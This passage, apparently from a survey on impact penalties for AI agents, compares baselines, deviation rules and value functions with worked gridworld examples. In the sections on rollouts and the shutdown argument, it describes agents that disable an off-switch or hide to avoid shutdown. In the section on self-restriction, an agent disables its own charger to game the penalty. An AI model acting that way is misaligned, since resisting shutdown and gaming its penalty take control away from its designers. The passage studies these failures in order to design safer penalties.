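RV_x(s) = (1 − γ)V_x(s) + γRV_x(I(s))

In a stochastic world, the last term becomes the average of RV_x over the states that could follow the no-op.

The 2019 paper prints a different recursion, (1 − γ)(V_x(s) + γRV_x(I(s))), which multiplies both terms by 1 − γ. This doesn't follow from the paper's definition. If nothing changes and V_x is always 1, the definition gives 1, while the printed recursion gives 0.1/0.91, or about 0.11. The extra factor also compounds at every step, so later states get almost no weight. The falling vase would get a penalty of about 0.0009 instead of 0.81. The paper's recursion for the unreachability penalty has a similar mistake, and gives a positive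 penalty even if the current state and the baseline are identical.

The correct version still discounts delayed effects. A lasting loss of 1 that begins k steps from now adds γ^k to the difference, so an agent can reduce its penalty by delaying the loss. A loss that begins 50 steps from now adds only 0.005 with γ = 0.9, but 0.61 with γ = 0.99.

Averaging over time before applying f also lets an early gain offset a later loss. Suppose a room would have stayed lukewarm, with a value of 0.5, but the agent burns all the firewood at once. The value is then 1 for seven steps and 0 from the eighth step onward, when the room is cold. With γ = 0.9, the rollout value is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 0.52, which is above the baseline of 0.5, so the loss-only penalty is 0.

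### Comparing at one later time

Turner and colleagues also use rollouts but compare them only at the end. Their planning agents take an action, do nothing until time step 9, and compare the auxiliary Q-values there with those after doing nothing throughout. This is simpler to compute and doesn't shrink the penalty for a late effect, so the falling vase would get the full penalty of 1. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that it doesn't account for effects that occur after the chosen time. Turner and colleagues found that the rollout's exact length made little difference as long as it included the relevant events. A designer can easily ensure this in a gridworld with 20-step episodes, but elsewhere would have to know in advance how long the damage takes to occur.

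The paper introduces rollouts with an off-switch example. The agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within the first two time steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step in which the agent is on. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The paper gives the no-op at step 1 a Q-value of γ/(1 − γ) = 9, so the one-step penalty for disabling the switch is 10 − 9 = 1.

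That value is too low under the paper's reward. The agent is still on at step 1 after choosing the no-op, so it earns 1 for that step. It can then disable the switch at step 2 and stay on. The no-op is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, the same as disabling the switch immediately, and the one-step penalty is 0. The printed figure would be correct if the agent lost one step of reward by choosing the no-op.

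The correction makes their point stronger. Each auxiliary Q-value assumes that the agent will do whatever suits that goal from the next step on, which here means disabling the switch just in time. The one-step comparison thus treats shutdown as avoidable anyway. Comparing the states that follow each action, with the all-change rule, gives these penalties:

| When the agent disables the switch | One-step comparison | Comparison after the time of shutdown | Rollout values |
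|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Step 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The rollout value at step 1 is 9 because the baseline still has one step, with a value of 10 and a weight of 0.1, in which the agent could save itself. Under the one-step comparison, an agent can avoid the whole penalty by acting one step early. Turner and colleagues say this is why their model-free agent, which has no model for computing rollouts, disabled the switch in their experiments.

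### The door and the red light

Rollouts penalize the action that starts the damage but give the agent no reason to prevent that damage afterward. Krakovna and colleagues show this with an example in the future-task paper. An agent must open the front door to leave for the store. If the door stays open, wind knocks over a vase inside. The agent can prevent this by closing the door behind it.

Let the value again be 1 for a whole vase and 0 for a broken one, with γ = 0.9 and a weight of 1. Before the agent opens the door, the rollout value is 1. Once the door is open, the vase is still standing but will break after one no-op, so the rollout value is 0.1. The penalty for opening the door is therefore 0.9.

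At the next step, the stepwise baseline is the open door and a broken vase, with a rollout value of 0. If the agent leaves the door open, its own state is the same and the penalty is 0. If it closes the door, its rollout value is 1, so the difference is 0 − 1 = −1. The loss-only rule ignores this gain, but the all-change rule penalizes it. The table adds up the penalties over the three steps to the store, without discounting, and includes the inaction baseline (without rollouts) for comparison:

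| Baseline and rule | Agent leaves the door open | Agent closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise with rollouts, loss-only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, all-change | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Inaction, either rule | 2 | 0 |

No penalty weight can correct the stepwise agent. Under the loss-only rule, the two plans have equal penalties at any β, so the agent leaves the door open if closing it takes any effort. Under the all-change rule, raising β makes closing the door even less attractive. If β is high enough, the agent stays at home, because opening the door incurs a penalty even if the agent closes it a moment later. With the inaction baseline, the comparison is still to a state where the agent is at home, the door is shut and the vase is whole, so closing the door avoids a penalty.

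Vika's 2020 post gives a more serious version. An agent has to drive along a straight road to point B, and a pedestrian is crossing at a red light on the way. Once the agent accelerates, the car keeps its speed if the agent does nothing. The rollout therefore penalizes the agent for the pedestrian's death when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. After that, running the light is the default and adds no penalty. Vika thinks the agent would probably even be penalized for stopping. An all-change rule would count the pedestrian's survival as a change, and even a loss-only rule could penalize stopping a little, because the car is now further from point B than it would be by default. With the inaction baseline, the car never left and the pedestrian is alive, so the agent has a reason to brake.

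Part of the problem is that the rollout assumes the agent will do nothing after its current action. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* gives the example of an agent that jumps and cannot plan for its landing in such a rollout. The paper suggests replacing inaction with another policy in the rollout from the agent's state, such as the agent's current policy. If the agent always closes the door after opening it, opening the door would then incur no penalty for the vase.

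However, this would penalize the agent repeatedly for the same effect, which the stepwise baseline was supposed to prevent. If the agent plans to break an egg at step 10, its policy rollout from every earlier step contains the broken egg, while the baseline rollout does not, so the agent would incur a penalty at each of those steps. The penalty would also change whenever the agent's policy changed during learning.

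### Which effects should the agent undo?

Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt are both offsetting, because the agent undoes its own earlier action and returns to the inaction baseline. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish them by the purpose of the task. In the conveyor belt example, the task is to save the vase, so undoing the rescue defeats it. In the door example, opening the door is only a means of getting to the store.

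A baseline has no information about the purpose of a task. Each of the standard ones therefore fails in at least one case:

| Baseline | Leaves the rescued vase in safety | Closes the door | Lets the person eat the sushi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inaction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stepwise with rollouts | Yes | No | Yes |

The inaction baseline fails on the belt only if the deviation measure penalizes the rescue. The starting-state baseline does well in the first two cases because both vases are whole at the start, but it gives the agent a reason to interfere with the sushi. A designer choosing between the other two baselines has to trade off preventing delayed damage against preventing harmful offsetting.

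Vika prefers to return to the inaction baseline and reward the agent in every state where the task remains done. The penalty then gives the agent a reason to close the door, while the reward stops it from undoing the task. This works for the vase on the belt but is less convincing as a general solution, because the three objections in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* (ignored side effects, tasks without an end and resistance to shutdown) apply here too. For example, if a robot has left a parcel in front of a fire exit, the reward for the delivered parcel also offsets the penalty for blocking the exit.

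The other proposal in Vika's post is to restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. This leaves the reward unchanged but can again miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent leaves the door open, reaches the store at step 2 and receives its reward, and the wind breaks the vase at step 5. The door is open in the restarted baseline too, so the vase breaks in both cases and the penalty is 0. Vika therefore adds inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode. At step 2, the vase is three steps from breaking, so the rollout value is 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. The old baseline, with the door shut, has a rollout value of 1. The agent incurs a penalty of 0.73, which it could have avoided by closing the door. The ordinary inaction baseline also needs a rollout at the end, to catch damage that happens after the episode is over.

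*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* concludes that offsetting is unsolved and suggests looking for a baseline that uses a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. For a task with a goal state, the graph shows which states are direct consequences of reaching the goal, and the agent could undo anything except those. This rule gets the vase and door examples right, because the whole vase is a consequence of taking it off the belt and the open door is a cause of reaching the store. But the blocked fire exit is a consequence of delivering the parcel, so the rule would forbid the robot to clear it. The paper leaves open how to extend the idea to tasks without a goal state.

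One practical advantage of the stepwise baseline is that it depends only on the previous state, so it has the Markov property that standard learning methods rely on. The inaction baseline also depends on how many steps have passed, so the same state can have different penalties at different times. Vika suggests comparing with a single state drawn at random from the initial inaction rollout, or computing a single penalty at the start for the agent's whole policy. Vika explains in a comment that the second option could involve picking a random number N, running both the agent's policy and the inaction policy for N steps, and comparing the results. This comparison requires a model of everything the agent might do, whereas an inaction rollout requires only a model of what happens when the agent does nothing.

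### Agents that restrict themselves

If a penalty depends on what the agent could do, the agent can lower the penalty by changing what it can do. Stuart Armstrong argued that impact penalties make an agent time-inconsistent, meaning that it would give up some reward now to limit its own later choices.

In an invented example, a robot patrols a corridor and passes its charger three times. Each time, it starts four steps away, comes within one step, and ends four steps away on the other side. The only auxiliary goal is to reach the charger, and γ is 0.9. The value of that goal is 0.9⁴ (about 0.66) from four steps away and 0.9 from one step away, so each approach raises the value by 0.24 and each departure lowers it by 0.24. With the stepwise baseline, the total undiscounted penalty is 0.73 under the loss-only rule and 1.46 under the all-change rule.

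Now suppose the robot can permanently disable its charging plug without losing any reward. Doing so incurs a single penalty of 0.66, because the value of reaching the charger falls to 0. The value stays there wherever the robot goes, so the patrol adds no further penalty. The robot is better off disabling the plug under either rule, even though it was not going to charge during the patrol. Rollouts don't prevent this, because nothing in this corridor changes while the robot stands still.

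Armstrong first made the argument against the stepwise baseline in an earlier post, but the argument doesn't depend on that baseline. *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (Stuart_Armstrong, 2020) attributes the inconsistency to the penalty's optimization over the agent's own actions, rather than to the stepwise baseline resetting every turn. If a penalty depends only on the current state and a fixed baseline state, it is an ordinary reward function, and the agent has no interest in restricting itself. With the stepwise baseline, the penalty also depends on the previous state, which is still common for a reward function. The inconsistency arises when the penalty depends on the set of available actions, as it does whenever V_x is an optimal value.

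The starting-state and inaction baselines can therefore have the same problem. In the corridor, the robot stays four steps from the charger under both baselines, with a value of 0.66. The all-change rule penalizes the robot whenever it is closer than that, which adds up to about 2.1 over the patrol. If the robot could add a delay to itself so that charging always took at least four steps, the penalty would disappear.

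The loss-only rule removes this incentive for the two baselines that the agent cannot influence, provided the baseline's value is still calculated for an unrestricted robot. Restricting the robot can only lower its value, and a lower value can never reduce a loss-only penalty. The rule doesn't protect the stepwise baseline, because once a robot has disabled its plug, the plug is also disabled in every later baseline.

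Whether the robot is time-inconsistent depends partly on how the designer formalizes the problem. Armstrong points out that a designer could record "plug disabled" as part of the state instead of removing an action. The robot would then formally be an ordinary, time-consistent reward maximizer, but it would still disable the plug. A commenter suggested having an evaluator outside the robot compute the penalty as if the robot had never restricted itself. This works in the corridor because disabling the plug would no longer change any of the values. The evaluator would have to know what the unrestricted robot could have done, and ignore anything the robot does to signal that its options have changed.

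## The deviation measure: counting losses only or all changes

The loss-only rule, max(d, 0), and the all-change rule, |d|, disagree only about gains, because

|d| = max(d, 0) + max(−d, 0)

and the last term is the size of the gain.

In the two-vase world, suppose both vases would have fallen and the agent saves vase 1. The baseline is s4 (both broken), from which the agent could reach only s4. It is now in s3 (only vase 2 broken), from which it can reach s3 and s4. It has lost nothing and gained one state out of four, so the undiscounted penalty is 0 under the loss-only rule and 1/4 under the all-change rule. Other cases work the same way:

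| What would have happened | What the agent did | Loss-only | All-change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both vases stay whole | Broke vase 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both vases stay whole | Broke both | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Both vases break | Saved vase 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Both vases break | Saved both | 0 | 3/4 |
| Vase 2 breaks | Saved vase 2, broke vase 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Under the all-change rule, the agent receives the same penalty for saving two doomed vases as for smashing two safe ones. Discounting makes the contrast between the rules slightly less sharp. With γ = 0.9, an agent that saves vase 1 is one step away from s4 instead of already there, so even the loss-only rule gives a penalty of 0.1/4, or 0.025, compared with 0.275 under the all-change rule.

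Judging by vases alone, nobody would choose to penalize gains. The case for doing so concerns what the agent might gain.

### Why penalize a gain?

Turner set out this case in a 2018 post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*. If bad impact is a decrease in our ability to achieve our goals, then impact in general is any change in that ability, up or down. Losses come from committing resources to one goal, which makes them unavailable for others. Gains come from acquiring things that help with almost any goal, such as money, computing power or better planning methods. For example, an agent that tunes an algorithm for its own task barely changes what else it could do, while one that builds a powerful general-purpose optimizer becomes better able to achieve nearly any goal. The second agent may have lost no options, in which case a loss-only penalty would be zero.

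The post also proves that an agent cannot change its ability to achieve its own goal without changing its ability to achieve at least one other goal. A goal here is a function that scores whole histories of actions and observations. If an action makes the histories that suit the agent's goal more likely, it also helps some other goal that scores those histories highly. The theorem assumes that the penalty covers every computable goal, so it gives no guarantee for a penalty that covers only a list of 30 reward functions.

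### The shutdown argument

Turner and colleagues concede that penalizing gains seems confusing at first, since nobody minds if the agent gets better at pursuing the correct goal. Their answer is that the designers also have to remain able to correct the agent. The argument runs as follows:

1. If the agent does nothing, its designers will shut it down.
2. After shutdown, it can achieve almost none of its auxiliary goals.
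3. If it avoids shutdown, for instance by hiding in the factory, it can achieve those goals better than in the baseline. Avoiding shutdown is therefore a gain.
4. The loss-only rule ignores gains, so the agent can hide without a penalty.
5. The agent earns task reward only while it is on, so it hides.

Take again the auxiliary goal of staying on, with a value of 10 for an agent that stays on and 0 for one that is off:

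| If the agent does nothing | What it does instead | Loss-only | All-change |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays on | Shuts itself off | 10 | 10 |
| Its designers shut it down | Avoids shutdown | 0 | 10 |

Turner and colleagues want an agent that accepts shutdown but has no incentive to shut itself off. The all-change rule discourages the agent both from avoiding a shutdown that would otherwise have happened and from shutting itself off when it would otherwise have kept running. The loss-only rule discourages it only from shutting itself off.

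The first premise depends on the baseline. In the starting-state baseline, the agent is on, so shutdown is a loss of 10 under either choice of f. With the stepwise baseline, the premise holds only if the comparison extends far enough ahead to include the shutdown, which is the purpose of inaction rollouts.

The second premise depends on how the designer models shutdown. In Turner and colleagues' gridworld, shutdown ends the episode and the auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1, so every auxiliary value falls to 0. If an auxiliary reward were instead −1 for every step the agent is on, its value would be −10 for staying on and 0 for being off. Avoiding shutdown would then lower the value, and the loss-only rule would penalize it. If the values measure reachability, an agent that is off can reach only its current state. Avoiding shutdown can reduce the reachability of that state only, so in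 a world with 100 states the loss-only penalty for avoiding shutdown is at most 1/100.

The off-switch results of Krakovna and colleagues do not carry over to Leike and colleagues' interruption world. An agent that does nothing there never enters the cell that can freeze it, so the first premise fails.

Shutdown may also be uncertain. *Towards a New Impact Measure* considers an agent that only thinks a human is likely to switch it off. If the probability of shutdown is p, doing nothing has an expected value of 10(1 − p) and disabling the switch has a value of 10, so the all-change penalty is 10p before weighting. A smaller p proportionally reduces both the penalty and the task reward that the agent can expect to save by disabling the switch. If the agent would lose a reward of G by being shut down, disabling the switch gains pG in expectation and incurs a weighted penalty of 10βp, so the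 agent disables it whenever G is above 10β, however small p is.

The all-change rule therefore penalizes avoiding shutdown, but a valuable enough task can outweigh the penalty. *Towards a New Impact Measure* addresses this by capping the task's utility, so that no plan is worth taking once its penalty exceeds the cap.

### What the all-change rule costs

Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing all differences can obstruct desirable changes more than penalizing only decreases does. Suppose a robot fetching a tool could free a jammed door with a light push. This would help with every auxiliary goal involving the room behind the door. Under the all-change rule, the robot would receive the same penalty for freeing the door as for jamming a working one.

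A designer could compromise by counting gains at a fraction c of their size:

f(d) = max(d, 0) + c · max(−d, 0)

Setting c = 0.2 reduces the penalty for saving both vases from 0.75 to 0.15. It also reduces the penalty for avoiding shutdown from 10 to 2, so the penalties for the useful gain and the harmful one fall by the same factor. Ignoring gains below some threshold would work better if repairs always produced small gains and survival always produced large ones. However, if freeing a door and avoiding shutdown raise the same goal's value by the same amount, every f gives them the same penalty for that goal.

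### Good and bad effects

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* extends this to a general objection that impact can be negative, neutral or positive, and its size does not show which. Its example is an AI system that runs a chemical plant. The system gets a reward for production and a penalty for the mass of waste it releases, compared with a plant that is not running. Several reactions can make the product, and each produces different waste.

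Suppose two reactions are equally productive, but one releases 1 ton of toxic waste and the other releases 3 tons of oxygen. The system prefers the toxic reaction at any positive penalty weight, and runs it unless the weight is high enough to shut the plant down. Changing f does not help, since any f that grows with the amount released still ranks the toxic reaction first.

Mass is easy to criticize as a measure because it doesn't track anything people care about. A value-difference measure with the auxiliary goal "supply drinking water from the river" would distinguish the two reactions, since only the toxic one makes that goal harder. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* acknowledges that value functions can express which side effects matter. But the designer then has to choose functions that are right across all possible states, and can get them wrong as easily as the original reward.

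Treating losses as bad and gains as good does not avoid this problem. The loss-only rule penalizes an agent for safely destroying a stock of nerve gas, because every goal that needs nerve gas becomes harder to achieve. The shutdown argument involves the opposite case, a gain that people should worry about.

The paper also calls for agents to produce good side effects that nobody anticipated. For example, if the plant's controller discovered a free way to capture carbon dioxide, it should do so. The all-change rule would discourage this if capturing the gas made any auxiliary goal easier. The loss-only rule would allow it if no goal became harder, but would offer no reward, so the controller would have no reason to make even a small effort.

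The paper's account of the penalty's purpose contains a reply. It splits the correct reward into a part about the task and a part about how to treat the environment in general, and describes a penalty on large changes as a coarse approximation of the second part. The designer knows what the task is for and can reward the intended changes directly, as with the omelette. The penalty only has to cover everything else. Unplanned changes there tend to be for the worse, so it is acceptable for the penalty to discourage an occasional good side effect.

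This answer is reasonable for the carbon dioxide, where the downside is a missed bonus, but poor for the choice between reactions. Both reactions complete the task equally well, so they earn the same task reward, and the penalty favors the worse one. The designer would have to measure something other than mass.

### Combining f with other value functions

Researchers have built all four combinations of the two rules with the two kinds of value function:

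| Value functions | Loss-only | All-change |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability of states | Relative reachability as published | Variant tested by Krakovna and colleagues |
| Optimal values of chosen rewards | "Decrease" variant of Turner and colleagues; also tested by Krakovna and colleagues | Attainable utility preservation as published |

Future-task rewards give the designer less freedom to choose f, because their loss-only f comes from the waiting rule. In a deterministic world, that rule gives the joint value min(V, V'), where V is the agent's value and V' is the reference agent's value. An all-change version would need V' − |V' − V|, which equals 2 min(V, V') − V, so the designer would have to double the joint value and subtract the agent's own value. The agent would then lose reward for being able to finish the next task sooner than the reference agent, which makes little sense as a model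 of future work.

Later methods differ in which f they use. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary values with scores from a set of overseers and keep the absolute value, so an action scored above the default receives the same penalty as one scored equally far below it.

The loss-only rule appears in work by Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*. Their agent learns Q-values for N randomly generated reward functions, which they call self-imagination, and receives the penalty

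(1/N) Σ_i |min(0, Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op))|

In this formula, min(0, ·) replaces every gain with 0, so the absolute value bars only turn losses into positive numbers. The penalty is therefore attainable utility with the loss-only rule and the stepwise baseline, although the bars make it look like the all-change rule. Tong and colleagues explain that they want to punish only actions that have negative effects.

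They add a second term for other people, based on theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think and want. The agent applies its own Q-values to the other person's situation and receives the average signed change as a reward, so gains for the person count in favor of an action and losses count against it.

The experiments use gridworlds based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, and it can smash any vats next to it. An agent that steps into a vat is stuck there for the rest of the episode, so it learns that being in a vat has a low value. With a vat in the way and nobody inside, 4 percent of vats survived when the agent had only its task reward, and 99.5 percent when it also had the loss-only penalty. The effect was weaker in another layout without people, where the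 penalty raised the share of surviving vats from 50 to 67 percent.

When a person was trapped in the vat blocking the way, the agent with only a task reward freed them 99 percent of the time, by accident. The loss-only penalty reduced this to 0.3 percent because it discouraged the agent from breaking the vat. Adding the term for other people raised the rescue rate to 99.8 percent. The agent learned which damage was worthwhile from a separate measure of the person's situation, with f unchanged. These results do not show whether the loss-only rule was the better choice, because Tong and colleagues did not test the all-change rule and none of their worlds has an off-switch.

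### Measuring the spread across goals

Both rules are normally averaged over the goals. In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposes measuring instead how unevenly the changes fall on different goals. If d_x is the change for goal x and m is the average of these changes over n goals, the measure is their standard deviation:

σ = √[(1/n) Σ_x (d_x − m)²]

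Hubinger doubts that adding an impact penalty to training would make a powerful system safe, and instead wants to use the measure to check whether a method of optimization is value-neutral, meaning that it would serve any goal about equally well. For each goal, d_x compares what the method would achieve when pursuing that goal with what doing nothing would achieve. A method that works much better for goals that are easy to specify would have a large spread in d_x across goals, and using it widely would shift the world toward the easily specified ones.

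The spread and the two averages respond to different things, as an example with two goals shows:

| Changes in value | Loss-only average | All-change average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise by 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Both fall by 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| One rises by 5, the other falls by 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |

Hubinger's first version took absolute values before computing the spread. This would have given the third case a spread of 0 too, even though it helps one goal at the other's expense. Hubinger removed the absolute values after Turner questioned them.

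The spread would miss the shutdown case if it were used as a side-effect penalty. A commenter on the post points out that avoiding deactivation is good for almost all goals, so the changes would hardly differ between goals. The spread would also be 0 for an action that made every goal harder to achieve by the same amount.

No choice of f in the general formula produces this measure. The square of the spread is the average of d_x², minus m². The average of d_x² fits the formula with f(d) = d², but m² combines the goals before applying any function, as empowerment does.

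The result also depends heavily on which goals the designer includes. Another commenter imagines a list containing both "many paperclips" and "many perpetual motion machines". Any competent method can increase the number of paperclips and none can produce a perpetual motion machine, so even a method that most people would call neutral has a large spread. The commenter suggests that rescaling the goals might fix this, but does not know how.

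## The value functions: which goals, whose, and with what discount

### One goal or many

A poor choice of goals can undermine a penalty as much as a poor baseline can. The clearest example is the unreachability penalty, 1 − R(s; s'), whose only goal is to get back to the baseline. One irreversible act lowers the value of that goal to 0, and further damage cannot lower it any more. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, the agent therefore gets the maximum penalty whether it breaks one vase or a hundred.

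Rewarding the agent for being able to return to its starting state has the same flaw. In the future-task paper, Krakovna and colleagues point out that this is the future-task reward with the starting state as the only possible goal. An agent that breaks an egg to make an omelette forfeits the whole reward, so it loses no more reward if it then sets the kitchen on fire. If every state is a possible goal, the agent loses more reward for the fire, because the fire puts many more states out of reach than the broken egg does.

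Magnitude insensitivity therefore comes from the choice of goals. To see how much the choice matters, take a room with 100 vases, all whole in the baseline, and an agent that can break them but not repair them. The table gives the loss-only penalty, without discounting, for three choices of goals, each averaged over its goals:

| Vases broken | Get back to the baseline | Reach each possible state | Keep each vase whole |
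|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1 | almost 1 | 1 |

The middle column shows relative reachability. Half of all possible states contain a whole vase 1, so breaking that vase puts half of them out of reach. Breaking each further vase halves the number of states still reachable, so the penalty for k broken vases is 1 − (1/2)^k. The first vase adds slightly more to the penalty than the other 99 together, and the eleventh adds only about 0.0005. Relative reachability passes the two-vase test, but after enough damage it becomes nearly as insensitive to further damage as the penalty it replaced.

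With one goal per vase, every vase counts equally. A single goal would work as well if its reward were the fraction of vases still whole. The number of goals matters less than whether further damage can still lower one of the values. Both approaches require somebody to think of vases in advance, which relative reachability was designed to avoid.

### The discount factor

Krakovna and colleagues give reachability its own discount factor, separate from the task's, so a designer can set it to 1 and still discount the task. The future-task method instead uses a single γ to discount the current task, set the chance that the task continues, and discount the next task.

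With a discount factor of 1, a robot could carry all the chairs in an office down to the cellar without a penalty, because it could carry them up again. A factor below 1 would add a penalty for the time needed to bring them back.

It also counts ordinary movement. If a goal is n steps away, moving one step further from it lowers its value by γ^n(1 − γ), while destroying it lowers its value by γ^n. Destroying the goal is therefore 1/(1 − γ) times as bad as stepping away from it, which is a factor of 2 for γ = 0.5, 10 for γ = 0.9 and 250 for γ = 0.996. The comparison gets worse if the goal that the agent destroys is far away and the goal it steps away from is near:

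| Discount factor | One step further from a goal 2 steps away | Permanent loss of a goal 20 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.000001 |
| 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.12 |
| 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Turner and colleagues found that with a low discount factor γ, the auxiliary values in their gridworlds depended mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so the agent incurred a substantial penalty just for moving. The agent needed more experience to learn the values when γ was very high.

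The discount also limits the choice of baseline. With the inaction baseline, a discounted penalty leads to offsetting on the conveyor belt, so Krakovna and colleagues conclude that a penalty meant to cover reversible changes must use the stepwise baseline.

Reachability reflects only the time it takes to reach a state, so Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding a term for rewards lost on the way. Attainable utility can include such losses without an extra term, because a designer can write an auxiliary reward that, for example, subtracts the energy used at each step.

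### Every state or a few rewards

Exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, and the number of states grows very quickly. A hypothetical Soko-coin grid with 20 free cells, two boxes and two coins in fixed places would have about 14,000 states and 190 million pairs, counting the positions of the agent and the boxes and whether each coin is still there. A third box and a third coin would raise this to 155,000 states and 24 billion pairs. In the real three-box version, the exact future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues ran out of memory.

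Their lower-compute version replaces the table of values with a universal value function approximator, a small neural network that takes a state and a goal as input. One part of the network turns the agent's state into five numbers, another part does the same for the goal, and the network combines the two lists into a value between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent updates its estimates for 10 goals drawn from a store of 100 states it has encountered. This makes the method feasible, but a state the agent has never visited cannot become a goal.

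Attainable utility preservation avoids the pairs by using a short list of reward functions, which can even be random. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, five functions that gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1 were enough. They explain this by saying that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals are correlated. Going for a hike makes it slower to get to the airport, and spilling paint in a factory hinders every objective that involves a clean floor. If this holds for most goals, an agent that preserves its ability to pursue some of them probably also preserves its ability to pursue the correct one, even if that one is not on the list, though Turner's thesis describes this only as a hope.

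The two-vase world shows why a handful of random reward functions can be enough. Suppose each of its four states has a random reward, and the value of a state is the best reward the agent can reach from it, ignoring the time it takes. After breaking vase 1, the agent can still reach two of the four states. It loses value if the best reward was in one of the other two, which happens with probability 1/2. If it breaks both vases, the probability is 3/4. These probabilities equal the relative reachability penalties. A single random reward function therefore fails to penalize breaking vase 1 half the time, while five independent ones all fail with probability 1/32.

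However, the loss shrinks as the number of states grows. The best of n random rewards averages n/(n + 1), so breaking vase 1 lowers the value from 4/5 to 2/3 on average, a loss of 0.13. In a world with 1,000 states, losing half of them lowers it by only 0.001, because a patient agent can almost always find another state nearly as good. Dividing by SCALE, the total auxiliary value, doesn't help, since each value is already close to 1. Discounting helps somewhat, because only nearby states are then worth much and the agent has fewer substitutes. Still, random rewards for individual states seem suited to small worlds. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that, for a larger environment, Turner's group used one auxiliary reward function computed by an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input.

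Turner's thesis also offers a more principled way to choose goals. It models the problem as a game in which a person knows the real objective but tells the agent only later. Until then, the agent does best by staying able to perform well on a range of plausible objectives. The goals are then whatever the person might ask for, and the weight w_x is the probability that they ask for x. Krakovna and colleagues similarly suggest learning the distribution of future tasks from human feedback.

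### The pedestrian and the pigeon

An exchange in the comments on Vika's post about baselines concerned how much human judgment these weights must contain. The post gave the example of an agent that drives through a red light and hits a pedestrian. Stuart Armstrong replied that this showed a need for "semantic structure", meaning some representation of what things mean to people. A pedestrian going from alive to dead is bad, while a pigeon going from the road into the air is fine.

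Vika disagreed, arguing that the example was about the baseline, which should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect, whether on a pedestrian or a pigeon. The deviation measure is meant to distinguish the two effects, and both relative reachability and attainable utility can do so because hitting the pedestrian eliminates more options than making the pigeon fly.

That is a good answer for this pair, since the pigeon can come back. Koen Holtman, who had worked on similar measures, then posed a harder choice. An agent must drive over one human, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. People have particular views about how these compare, and Holtman doubted that anyone could reproduce those views by adjusting constants in a formula that counts lost options.

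Relative reachability does badly on Holtman's question. Suppose a state records only which pedestrians and pigeons are alive, all of them are alive in the baseline, and the agent could run over any of them. With equal weights and no discount, the penalty is 1/2 for killing one pedestrian and 3/4 for killing two pigeons, because each death halves the number of reachable states, as with the vases.

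Weights on states help less than one might expect. Suppose the world contains one pedestrian and one pigeon, each either alive or dead, and the designer cares nothing about the pigeon. The designer puts a weight of a on each of the two states in which the pedestrian is alive and b on each of the other two, with 2a + 2b = 1. The penalty for killing the pedestrian is then 2a, which is at most 1, while the penalty for killing the pigeon is a + b, which is always 1/2. The designer can reduce the pigeon penalty only by giving extra weight to states in which the pigeon is dead, because each goal is an exact state of the whole world and half of the goals involving a live pedestrian also require a live pigeon.

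Reward functions don't have this problem. If the goal "pedestrian alive" has a weight of 0.99 and "pigeon alive" has a weight of 0.01, the penalties are 0.99 and 0.01. These weights are human judgments of the kind Holtman had in mind.

Turner answered by separating two purposes of impact measures: stopping advanced agents from catastrophically seeking power, and preventing ordinary side effects, such as running over ten cats instead of two pigeons. Turner thinks that if the first has a clean solution, it will not require semantic structure. For the second, Turner thinks a penalty can make substantial progress without explicit semantic structure, but that a full solution would need it. Holtman was less sure that the first purpose can be met without such structure. Holtman thinks power-seeking becomes catastrophic mainly when two or more parties with different goals compete, so a model of the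 problem should include more than one party.

Vika then clarified that semantic structure is probably unavoidable, though worth minimizing. An agent might learn much of it without explicit human input, by observing how people have arranged the world. A designer could then incorporate it into the weights, for instance those on states where the cats are alive. Holtman replied that human knowledge can also enter a penalty indirectly. If "bad impact" means that the owner presses a dislike button, the signal is a single bit, but it depends on the owner's whole understanding of what matters.

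Nobody in the exchange had a way to rank the cats and the pigeons without human judgment, and by the end their disagreement about side effects was mostly about where that judgment should come from.

Turner also raised a problem that better weights may not solve, which is that some effects are too far from the agent to count as a loss of its own options. If the agent causes vases to break on the other side of the planet, Turner expects that this will never affect its optimal values. A calculation for a goal that requires the agent to go and use such a vase is consistent with this. At 5,000 steps and γ = 0.996, losing the vase lowers the value by about two billionths. If the reward were instead for the vase being whole, the value would fall by the full amount at any distance, but the designer would have to know about the vase, and the agent would have to predict what happens to it.

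### Other people's values

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) argues that the future-task method and attainable utility preservation protect futures only in the form of the agent's own options. Those options can differ from other people's, since a vase on the other side of the planet from the agent may be right next to somebody else.

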